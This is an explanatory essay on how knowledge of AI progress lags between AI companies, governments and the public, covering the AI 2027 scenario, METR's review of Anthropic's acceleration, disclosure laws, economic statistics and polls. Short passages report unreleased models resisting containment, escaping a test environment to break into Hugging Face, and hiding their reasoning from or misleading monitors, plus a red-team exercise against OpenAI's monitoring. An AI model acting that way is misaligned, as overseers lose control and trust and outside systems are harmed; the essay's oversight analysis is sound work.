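*AI 2027* follows this process month by month. Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario in April 2025, after about 25 tabletop exercises, as their best guess at one of many possible futures. The leading company, OpenBrain, and its models are fictional. All the months in the table are still in the future.

| 2027 | Inside OpenBrain | US government | Public |
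|---|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2 speeds up research, and the company keeps it in-house | A few dozen officials know what it can do | Has only older, weaker models |
| March to May | Agent-3, a superhuman programmer, runs in 200,000 copies | The president sees an early version and advisers agree AGI is probably near | Cannot use Agent-2 or Agent-3 |
| July and August | The company announces AGI and releases a smaller Agent-3 | The White House begins to take in the intelligence explosion | Uses the smaller Agent-3 |
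| September and October | Agent-4 is better than any human at AI research | Officials join a new oversight committee | Learns in October, from a leaked memo, that Agent-4 exists |

In AI 2027, OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Agent-3 to the public four months after it has the full model. In the faster of the scenario's two endings, superintelligence arrives by the end of the year, about five months after OpenBrain announces AGI. For part of that time, the public doesn't know about the model doing the research.

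Officials hear about Agent-2 much earlier than the public. The company presents it to them in February, but the White House does not fully grasp what is happening until August. In the terms used earlier, the government detects the change about six months before it recognises it.

The scenario usefully illustrates how the three groups' knowledge could diverge, but it is not evidence that this will happen. Its dates depend on assumptions about the pace of research, and its account of who knows what depends on choices by a company, a government and a leaker.

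### Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI

The fullest public account of the real gap is Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article published on 24 November. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told Mills that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, and the models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. The models have not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

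These sources are anonymous, and "far more powerful" isn't a measurement. But some of what the unreleased models have done is public. Mills cites a mathematician at Anthropic who presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with the help of an unreleased research version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Unreleased models were also behind the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

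Anthropic has disclosed an internal model, called Model 2, that it does not plan to sell. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the risk report in which the company revealed it. The report came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, so Model 2 had existed for at least a month before the public learned about it.

Safety is one reason to hold a model back. Mills reports that both companies have struggled to make their unreleased models safe enough for the public. Some insiders believe researchers can fix this, while others are unconvinced and want the companies to stop training new models. A company that decides not to release a model can still use it in-house.

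According to Mills, people at OpenAI and Anthropic are now debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. A company could still sell business or scientific products that use such a model without releasing the model itself. OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

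Holding back a dangerous model protects people from misuse, but it also lengthens the time in which only the company knows what the model can do. If the company keeps using the model to develop its successor during that time, delaying the release increases the company's hidden lead. Only restrictions on internal use or training would prevent this.

### The evidence METR could not publish

On the day of publication, news outlets including Scripps News reported METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled (*Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. It found some of the redactions hard even to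 describe without revealing what they covered.

The missing material includes forecasts of how future models will score and, as Mowshowitz notes, the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Both are directly relevant to how quickly superintelligence could follow AGI, because they concern whether progress will keep accelerating.

Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could help other developers go faster. Anyone who wants a longer buffer period should take this seriously, since a detailed account of which methods doubled one company's pace might double the pace of its competitors. But the same argument would justify hiding almost anything informative about acceleration, and Anthropic also has a commercial interest in hiding it. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which could give legislators the evidence without necessarily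 giving it to rivals.

Publishing the redacted evidence in full would still leave questions open. METR says that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to put it together.

### When insiders disagree about a threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle increasingly dangerous models, includes a threshold for when AI is greatly accelerating the company's research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold is met if either a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought before.

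The second route also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend, if it continued, seem likely to bring still more acceleration. Anthropic can meet the threshold even if it only expects a doubling and has not yet observed one. The policy allows this because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, so a company that waited for proof would act late.

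Over about three months in 2026, Anthropic and METR gave several answers to whether the company had reached this point.

| Date | Statement |
|---|---|
| 14 August | Anthropic's public risk report puts the acceleration at less than double |
| 26 October | Anthropic warns investors that it may notice an acceleration only after it has happened |
| 2 November | Anthropic adds that this has already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
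| 5 November | METR finds it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July |
| 9 November | Anthropic does not consider its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, but is uncertain |
| 10 November | Anthropic tells investors it has met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall pace |

The public version of the August statement was more confident than the private one. Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", although it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR used figures from that version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator, and argued that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

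In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe. They disagreed about whether the early warning should already have gone off, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it should not have. Cotra, who saw only the public version of METR's assessment, thought in early November that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold.

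Some of these statements are compatible. Cotra was judging where things stood in November, while the reviewers were judging July. Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5.2 concerned one model, while its statement to investors concerned where its research was heading. But some of the disagreement is real, even among people with far better access than any legislator has. Applying the threshold requires estimating how fast the company would have moved without AI, which nobody can observe directly. A measurement with wide error bars also can't distinguish 1.97 from 2.

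If Anthropic did cross the threshold by 15 July, it took almost four months to tell investors. At double the old pace, that is nearly eight months' worth of progress. The first people to understand what was happening would not have been certain of it, so it would be too simple to say that the company knew during those months.

Insiders may also come to understand less of their own companies' research. Anthropic warned in its filing that, as Claude does more of the research, the organisation could lose track of processes that people then struggle to understand or control. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or give the people monitoring them a misleading account of it. A company could therefore know that research had sped up without knowing exactly what its models were doing.

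### Risk reports and outside evaluators

The companies' risk reports are the most detailed regular source for outsiders. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on unreleased models, how the company reviews a model before staff use it, and how it monitors that use. It also includes Claude's review of one of the risk assessments. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that the company revealed a lot it did not have to, some of it alarming, but adds that this view assumes Anthropic did not leave out the worst.

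The reports can be slow to reveal problems. The August report disclosed that filters meant to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not been running on contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026. The public learned of this fifteen months after the lapse began. The company also sets the standards it uses to assess its own models, and the same report introduced a revised threshold for automated research.

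Outside evaluators can correct some of this. In its February report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support this conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one when summarising a staff survey. METR still agreed with the conclusion because more evidence had come in since the model's release. METR had tested the model, and nobody had publicly reported it automating a key field of research.

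That last check works only for a model that people outside the company can use. If Anthropic had kept Opus 4.6 to itself, the public's silence would not have been evidence.

The terms of access also vary between reviews. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report. The company had the right to redact their findings or veto publication, but did neither. For the acceleration assessment two weeks later, METR had far more access, and Anthropic redacted heavily. According to Brinsa, METR still neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models.

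Evaluators also depend on the companies for access to models. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which give it this access. An evaluator that embarrassed a company could lose it. There is no sign that this risk has changed METR's conclusions, and METR has criticised Anthropic in public more than once, but the companies decide whether to allow further assessments.

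Evaluators can test how well a company monitors its own models. METR's *Updates* describes an exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at Anthropic in March had the same result. A more capable AI with constant access might find such vulnerabilities too.

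### What the law requires about internal models

California and the EU require large AI developers to disclose information about risk, and New York will do so from January 2027. METR's guide to these rules for company staff also covers an Illinois law, SB 315. The rules mostly apply to models that reach customers and impose weaker duties on internal models.

| | In force | Reporting on internal use | Deadline for serious incidents |
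|---|---|---|---|
| **California: SB 53** | Since January 2026 | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments to a state agency, normally every three months | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| **New York: RAISE Act** | From January 2027 | Broadly similar to California's | 72 hours |
| **EU: AI Act and its Code of Practice** | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Little for a model that a company uses purely internally | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, for companies that signed the code |

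California goes furthest in addressing the gap. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and the framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. But the developer must publish a report on a particular model only when it makes that model available to others. It must also send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule it proposes, but California exempts these summaries from its public-records law.

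The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models that companies place on the European market. A developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that such a model meets, or will meet, the computing threshold for "systemic risk". Guidance in the Act's preamble excludes models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product and don't affect people's rights. Lawyers could argue over whether a research model used to build the next commercial model is excluded.

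Suppose a company finished AGI on 1 January and used it only for its own research, which then went twice as fast. A California state agency might receive a confidential summary of the risks by the end of March, when the company would already have made six months' worth of progress at its old pace. The Commission might hear nothing until the company planned to sell the model. In all three places, the shortest deadlines are for reporting accidents and other dangerous incidents, and a doubling of research speed doesn't trigger any deadline.

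Anthropic disclosed under securities law, rather than AI law, that it had met its threshold. Companies that offer shares to the public in the United States must tell investors about material risks, and Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October, then amended it twice. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Securities law therefore made this information public sooner than AI law, but only because Anthropic happened to be selling shares that month.

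Whistleblowers could reveal some of what companies still don't disclose. California's law protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a specific and substantial danger to the authorities or to a superior. The law also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

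These protections suit a worker who finds a hidden safety failure better than they suit an engineer who notices that the AI now does most of the team's research. That engineer may not work on risk, and may not know of any breach of the law or be able to point to a specific danger. Talking to a newspaper is riskier still, and the Axios account came from anonymous conversations with a reporter.

### Whether secrecy could last

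Competition is probably the best reason to expect secrecy to fail. Companies need income to pay for chips, and a company that kept its best model in-house would lose customers to rivals who sold theirs. Kokotajlo and colleagues imagine that OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind it. If one of those rivals released a comparable model as soon as it could, the public would see AGI within nine months of OpenBrain building it, even if OpenBrain kept its own model secret.

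Nine months is still a long time when research is moving quickly. Rivals might also make the same choice as the leader, since an AI that speeds up research can be worth more to a company when used internally than when sold to customers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's prospectus as saying that its core plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to competitors without it. On that reading, competition pushes companies to use their best models for research first. They would still face pressure to sell something, but they could sell a smaller or older model, as OpenBrain does in July.

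Information also leaks through staff, because thousands of people work at these companies and some of them talk. The Axios account shows that a rough description of a model can get out while the model is still secret. But the account contained no measurements, and readers could not check how strong the models were. A company could also restrict its most important results to a small group, though this would hinder its own research somewhat.

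Data centres are much harder to hide than models. Satellite images, planning documents and electricity connections show roughly how much computing power a company is building, but not whether the chips are serving customers or running AI researchers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, so someone who watched only the buildings would have missed it. Sarma and colleagues think the companies are best placed to track how far AI has automated research, and that outsiders inferring it from indirect signs would be far less reliable. They also expect each company to hesitate to share such figures alone, for fear of rivals and regulators, and suggest industry agreements or government help with sharing them.

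Companies therefore probably could not keep their progress completely secret for a year or more, at least while several of them are close together and still selling their models. The public will probably learn the details several months late, as it already does. Even when a company discloses its progress, people may not believe it. About six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic estimated in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that its research was going at least 1.5 times as fast. As Mowshowitz points out, METR's finding still surprised many people who follow AI for a living, including some at METR.

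## Signs in the economy and in public opinion

People who don't read AI companies' risk reports would learn about AGI from its effects, such as new products, lost jobs or unusual economic figures. Those effects could appear long after the companies had developed AGI.

### Three pictures of takeoff

Cotra prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technology, which includes fields such as batteries, materials, industrial chemistry and robotics. Her unit is a year of progress at the average pace of roughly the past two decades. She imagines that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many such years of progress the fields would then make in each calendar year. If batteries had been getting 8% cheaper every year, ten years of progress in one calendar year would cut their price by more than half, and car buyers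 would notice.

Cotra describes three answers.

| | AI after it can do all the science | Physical technology at first | Physical technology later |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast takeoff** | Improves itself to a vastly superhuman level within months | Hardly any faster | Centuries of progress in months, weeks or days |
| **Slow takeoff** | Improves more gradually, because it also has to automate the physical work of making chips and power | Visibly faster, even before AI can do all the science | A world nobody would recognise, within years |
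| **No takeoff** | Helps research modestly, or only stops it from slowing down | About the same | About the same, or a little faster |

Outsiders would get the least warning in the fast scenario. While AI is improving AI, the gains come from better software on chips that companies already own, and require no new mines or factories. Engineers inside the company might see years of progress in a few months while the shops look the same as a year earlier. In the slow scenario, the feedback loop needs robots, power stations and chip factories that run without people. Neighbours, suppliers and planning officials would see some of those before AI could do all the science.

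For its first months, a fast takeoff would look much like no takeoff to outsiders, because battery prices and the unemployment rate wouldn't have changed yet. Sceptics who point to an ordinary economy therefore have good evidence that a slow takeoff isn't far along, but hardly any evidence against a fast one.

People also disagree about how far the physical world would lag behind the software. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI could run and expand its own mines, factories and power plants with no human help. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty. Six years before the debate, Lee visited a university where small delivery robots worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. Their maker has grown a lot since, but the robots still aren't everywhere. Lee expects humanoid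 robots to need another ten to twenty years after the first prototype with all the abilities of a human body.

Cotra replies that today's humanoid robots are probably limited more by their software than by their hardware. If so, a software explosion would make the existing robots far more useful. But there are few of them, and even if production doubled every year, it would take about thirteen years to grow from 10,000 a year to 100 million. Cotra also considers a faster route, in which a superintelligence directs laboratory work and develops tiny machines that copy themselves. This could shorten the lag enormously, but it would start only once superintelligence existed, so it couldn't serve as a warning.

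### Christiano's growth test

World output combines the effects of technology across every field. In 2018 Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* quotes the full definition, which also includes an eight-year doubling before the first two-year one. Each doubling time corresponds to a steady growth rate.

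| World output doubles in | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the present pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

Even the "slow" takeoff in this test means growth about six times as fast as today's. An economy growing 4% a year, which would be a boom in most rich countries, would still take almost eighteen years to double.

AI Impacts checked whether economic growth has ever sped up more abruptly than in Christiano's slow takeoff. It found one case between 4000 and 3000 BC, when world output doubled in 1,000 years after never having doubled in 4,000 years or less. There was probably an earlier case around the beginning of farming. Records from those times are very sparse, but in the last 5,000 years every doubling seems to have followed an earlier one that took no more than four times as long. This is only a moderate reason to expect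 a slow takeoff, because no earlier technology could do research.

A slow takeoff by this definition might still surprise people. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers AI that can replace human workers perfectly and whose output triples every year. The figures below show that case, with human output growing 3% a year. They are rounded and in arbitrary units.

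| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 4% |
| 1 | 103 | 4 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 13 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 38 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 102% |

Total output more than doubles between year 0 and year 4 and doubles again in year 5, so this counts as a slow takeoff. But growth in year 1 is only 6%, which a rich country can reach while recovering from a recession. A cautious finance ministry that waited for two consecutive years of growth above 20% would not see them until the end of year 4, when AI would already be producing half of total output.

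Christiano's test also depends on output, and superintelligence could arrive before output reacts. For output to double in the four years ending in late 2027, it would have had to grow about 19% a year since late 2023, and it hasn't. Christiano now puts the chance of superintelligence arriving within a year at about one in three. If it did, it would come before the four-year doubling. The economy might still pass the test afterwards, but too late to provide a warning.

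### Why adoption could take decades

The best-known case for slow effects is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that AI, like electricity, will profoundly change the economy and society, but over decades.

In slides of the same title for a World Bank conference, Narayanan divides the path from invention to effect into four stages, each with its own delay. In law, for example, a model passes the bar exam, but a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. A company then has to turn the model into a product that doesn't invent cases. Next, lawyers have to find out which jobs it does well. Finally, firms, courts and professional bodies may have to change how they work, what they charge for and who is liable for mistakes.

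According to the slides, about 40% of American adults use generative AI, but people use it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The slides estimate that this raises labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, which in effect assumes that AI makes those hours about 25% more productive. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress in a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that making a tool available is different from people using it. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. These figures describe 2025 or earlier, before agents could finish a long programming task alone, so today's are probably higher.

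Superintelligence could follow AGI quickly even if most of the economy adopts AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects "even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly", so on their account the economy would look much the same whether AI research had stalled or doubled its pace. An AI company can give a new model to its own researchers as soon as the model works, without waiting for courts, hospitals or insurers to change their rules. Adoption in the AI industry, which matters most for self-improvement, could therefore run years ahead of adoption everywhere else.

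Narayanan and Kapoor reply that self-improvement wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the software. A system can't remove a shortage of real-world data or a safety regulation by redesigning itself. They also think researchers are nowhere near recursive self-improvement, but concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves it. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had probably doubled makes "nowhere near" harder to defend than it was in 2025, though it doesn't establish that anyone has achieved recursive self-improvement.

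Narayanan and Kapoor also assume that risks arise when people deploy AI, rather than when they develop it. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 complicates this premise. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still testing the models involved when they escaped the test environment and broke into another company's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that connecting an agent to real computers is already a kind of deployment, but then much deployment happens before the public has heard of the model.

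### Mathematical breakthroughs and the job market

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted four pages on a personal website announcing that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Pagel (2026) reports in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that the formal, computer-checkable proof ran to 17 million lines. The hypothesis was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one of these by the start of 2026, and AI helped to solve two more that year.

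Nobody could have learned this from jobs or growth figures, because a proof doesn't create or eliminate jobs by itself, and it makes nothing cheaper until someone finds a use for it.

Practical uses of AI discoveries may come slowly. OpenAI published a large batch of AI-generated results in October, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of them. One was a faster method for the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its frequencies. Textbooks had long treated the old speed as about the best possible, but the improvement was too small to matter on any real computer. Aaronson expects practical uses to follow once people understand the ideas in all 372 papers in the batch, which could take years unless AI helps to understand them too.

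Output per hour worked should show more direct signs, since AI that does people's work ought to raise it. But even a gain of seven-eighths of a percentage point, the top of Narayanan's range, would be hard to detect, because productivity growth often changes by more than that from year to year.

The most suggestive job figures are for young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found a 13% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the American jobs most exposed to AI.

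That makes it plausible that AI has kept some young Americans from getting their first job. But employers who expect AI to improve may stop hiring beginners before it can do their work. In that case, the figures would reflect managers' beliefs about AI as much as its abilities. Either way, young workers in a few occupations are too small a group to change the national unemployment rate much.

Layoffs are not a clearer sign. In July 2026 ABC News reported thousands of AI-related job cuts in industries including tech and airlines. Thousands of cuts over several months are hard to notice in a country where employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people a month. The true number of AI-related cuts could be higher if firms avoid mentioning AI, or lower if they blame AI for cuts they made for other reasons.

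Software is probably the best place to look for early effects, because programmers took up AI sooner than almost anyone. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more finished programs, and Anthropic thought its engineers' eightfold rise in lines of code overstated the gain. Stages that AI hasn't sped up as much, such as deciding what to build and checking that it works, can delay a release. Demand may also limit output, since people don't need eight times as many apps that do the same thing. If programmers can write far more code while their customers notice little, people further from the industry will notice even less.

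### How late and noisy the statistics are

Monthly job figures are among the quickest economic statistics, but they can be badly wrong at first. In September 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that it had overcounted American jobs in March 2025 by 911,000. Growth figures take longer to publish. The first official estimate for the quarter in which Alpöge posted the proof won't appear until early 2027, and statisticians will revise it after that.

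Small effects also take a long time to distinguish from ordinary ups and downs. Suppose growth in output per hour normally varies by about one percentage point from year to year, and AI raises the average by half a point. Even if economists knew the old average exactly, they would need about sixteen years of data to be reasonably confident of the change, whereas a five-point rise would stand out in the first year.

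Economic statistics are therefore decent at detecting an economic transformation that is already under way, but poor at detecting a change in what AI can do. In the table of tripling AI output, they would show something extraordinary by year 3. If a company went from AGI to superintelligence in twelve months on chips it already had, they would show almost nothing, except perhaps in its revenue and electricity use.

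### Did AGI already go "whooshing by"?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested for years that people would hardly notice AGI. At Davos in early 2024, he said it would change the world "much less than we all think" (Futurism). Later that year, he imagined people saying, about five years later, that "the AGI moment came and went" (Wccftech's *OpenAI’s CEO Sam Altman Predicts AGI Could Appear Within Five Years*). In a 2025 interview with the investment firm a16z, he said AGI "won't actually be the singularity" (Windows Central's *Altman predicts AGI will reshape society before we're ready*).

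By December 2025, Altman was speaking of AGI in the past tense. In the podcast interview published with Kantrowitz (2025), *Sam Altman on OpenAI's Plan to Win*, he suggested agreeing that "AGI kinda went whooshing by" without changing the world that much, although he said it would in the long term. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes him more fully, including his admission that the industry had never defined AGI.

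If AGI did exist by then, Altman was mostly right about the following year, since most people kept doing the same jobs and living much as before. But that conclusion depends almost entirely on whether AGI existed. Without a definition, anyone can declare at a calm moment that AGI has already arrived, and the calm then appears to confirm that it was harmless. If no one has yet built a system that matches people across most cognitive work, an uneventful 2026 is no evidence about what will happen when someone does.

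Altman's other statements also make the claim less comforting. In *Three Observations* (Altman, 2025), he expected people to keep falling in love and hiking in nature, but he also expected the future to arrive "in a way that is impossible to ignore". In July 2026 he said on another podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News defines the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself, so he may have been describing research rather than daily life. These remarks are consistent if AGI changes little at first and a great deal later, which is a reasonable view and close to what Narayanan and Kapoor say about adoption.

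Society barely noticing AGI would be much less reassuring if superintelligence followed within a year or two. The large later effects of AGI would then overlap with those of something far more capable, and people would have carried on as usual during the buffer period. Altman voiced a version of this worry in a conversation at Stanford, Stanford eCorner's *The Subtle Dangers of AGI* (2024). He was more concerned about subtle dangers than cataclysmic ones because people are more likely to overlook them, and he wondered whether society could adapt quickly enough.

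Superintelligence might also go unnoticed under the definition he gave Kantrowitz's listeners. He suggested a system that would do better than any person, even one assisted by AI, as US president, head of a major company or head of a large laboratory. No one could tell whether a system met that definition until voters or a company board gave it one of those jobs or a very similar one.

OpenAI's announcements have not made AGI easier to recognise. When the company launched its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and would not say that OpenAI was formally declaring it. In *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, Siegler (2026) treated the line as marketing and complained that a computer still couldn't arrange to get his mother home from the airport. That is a sensible reaction to a vague claim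 from a company with a product to sell, but it would be just as natural if the claim were true.

### What people say about AI

Most Americans are uneasy about AI. In a poll of US adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said that AI was developing too fast, 27% that its pace was about right and 8% that it was too slow. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten also thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while about half said the same of promoting innovation.

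Other polls from the same autumn had similar results. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found 73% concerned that AI could threaten human survival, although people worried more about humans using AI to do harm. In the same poll, 86% favoured independent safety standards. Most Americans believe AI could destroy humanity, according to a Politico poll reported in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). More than half of US voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI at all, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026). In *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and were optimistic about what AI could do for science.

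These results suggest that the public has noticed something. People don't need to understand effective compute to want a slower pace, and politicians who wanted to act would have plenty of support. But the questions measure worry and policy preferences. Someone can answer "too fast" because of data centres, faked videos or a relative who can't find work, without any view on whether AI has matched human experts. Opposition to superintelligence also doesn't show when a voter expects it to arrive. All the polls are American, so they show little about countries where people may have different hopes for AI.

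People who use AI can also misjudge what it can do. The 40% of American adults in Narayanan's slides includes people who ask a chatbot for recipes, and they can't tell from a recipe whether the model can also prove theorems. Many people also judge AI by a free or older version. A frequent user could easily have a less accurate idea of the best systems than someone who never uses AI but reads science news.

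Science journalism hasn't been a reliable guide. Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* (2026) dates AI's ability to solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics to about mid-May. In June the best model answered six or seven of ten research-level questions in a test called First Proof. Howlett's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (2026) presented this as a mediocre result, and Husain's *AI just took the world's hardest maths test and humans won* (2026) presented it as a defeat, though probably very few mathematicians could have answered six of those questions alone. Readers of either headline would reasonably have concluded that AI was still some way behind mathematicians, five months before it helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

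Polling questions can be out of date in the same way. On 21 November, the day after the proof, YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked people to predict whether AI will be able to solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't, although AI had already been doing so for months.

A better survey would ask people to sort a dozen tasks into those AI can do today and those it can't. Pollsters could repeat it every few months to measure how far public knowledge lags behind the technology. If the public typically learned of a new ability eighteen months after it appeared, a one-year interval between AGI and superintelligence would be over before most people knew it had started. Asking whether AGI has arrived would be less useful, because a "yes" might only mean that someone had heard Brockman's slogan.

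Mathematicians recognised the change quickly because they could check the results and knew how long their colleagues had been stuck. One group of them, the Association for Human Mathematics, condemned OpenAI's October release, protesting that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Aaronson disagreed with the group and wanted mathematicians to press AI companies on safety and the pace of progress. Accountants, doctors and civil servants could judge AI equally well in their own fields, but they may have little reason to look closely until it can do their work.

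## How quickly institutions recognise and respond to new technology

Even if civil servants recognised AGI as quickly as mathematicians recognised the Riemann proof, their governments would still have to agree on a response and turn it into rules, which usually takes longer than a year or two.

### A century of decisions in ten years

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought imagine that all the inventions, discoveries and political changes of 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. The first test of an atomic bomb would have come about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission, and the Second World War would have lasted about seven months.

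People would also have less time to make individual decisions. If events had moved ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, would have had less than an hour to talk his captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Kennedy's brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the administration had had to decide within 24 hours, it would have taken a course "filled with far more risks".

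If people's thoughts and conversations also sped up tenfold, history would take the same course, only faster. But people can't think or talk ten times as fast, and elections and parliamentary sessions would still follow the usual calendar. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology advances at its real pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello.

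A tenfold speed-up across all technology is far beyond anything researchers have measured. METR's estimate for Anthropic was about twofold, and it covered only AI research. By the same arithmetic, a doubling is like being awake for eight hours and twenty minutes a day, which people could probably manage. The thought experiment also doesn't show how much institutions can speed up when they have to.

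### How long four earlier responses took

| | Detection | First official action | Recognition | Main binding rule | Detection to rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nuclear fission** | December 1938: Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann find barium in uranium they have bombarded with neutrons | October 1939: a US advisory committee on uranium meets | July 1941: Britain's MAUD Committee concludes that a bomb is feasible | August 1946: US Atomic Energy Act | 7½ years |
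| **Ozone depletion** | June 1974: Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warn in *Nature* that chemicals called CFCs could destroy ozone | 1975: Oregon passes a ban on CFC spray cans | September 1976: the US National Academy of Sciences supports the warning | January 1989: the Montreal Protocol takes effect | 14½ years |
| **COVID-19** | 31 December 2019: Wuhan reports a cluster of pneumonia cases | 31 December 2019: Taiwan starts checking passengers from Wuhan | 20 January 2020: China confirms that the virus spreads between people | 23 January 2020: Wuhan locks down | 23 days |
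| **General-purpose AI in the EU** | November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT | March 2023: Italy's data-protection authority blocks ChatGPT | June 2023: the European Parliament backs rules for the models behind such systems | August 2025: the AI Act's duties for these models apply | 2 years 8 months |

Only the COVID response produced its main rule within two years. Four famous cases are too few to give a typical response time, and historians could argue for other dates, but the reasons the response times differed are informative.

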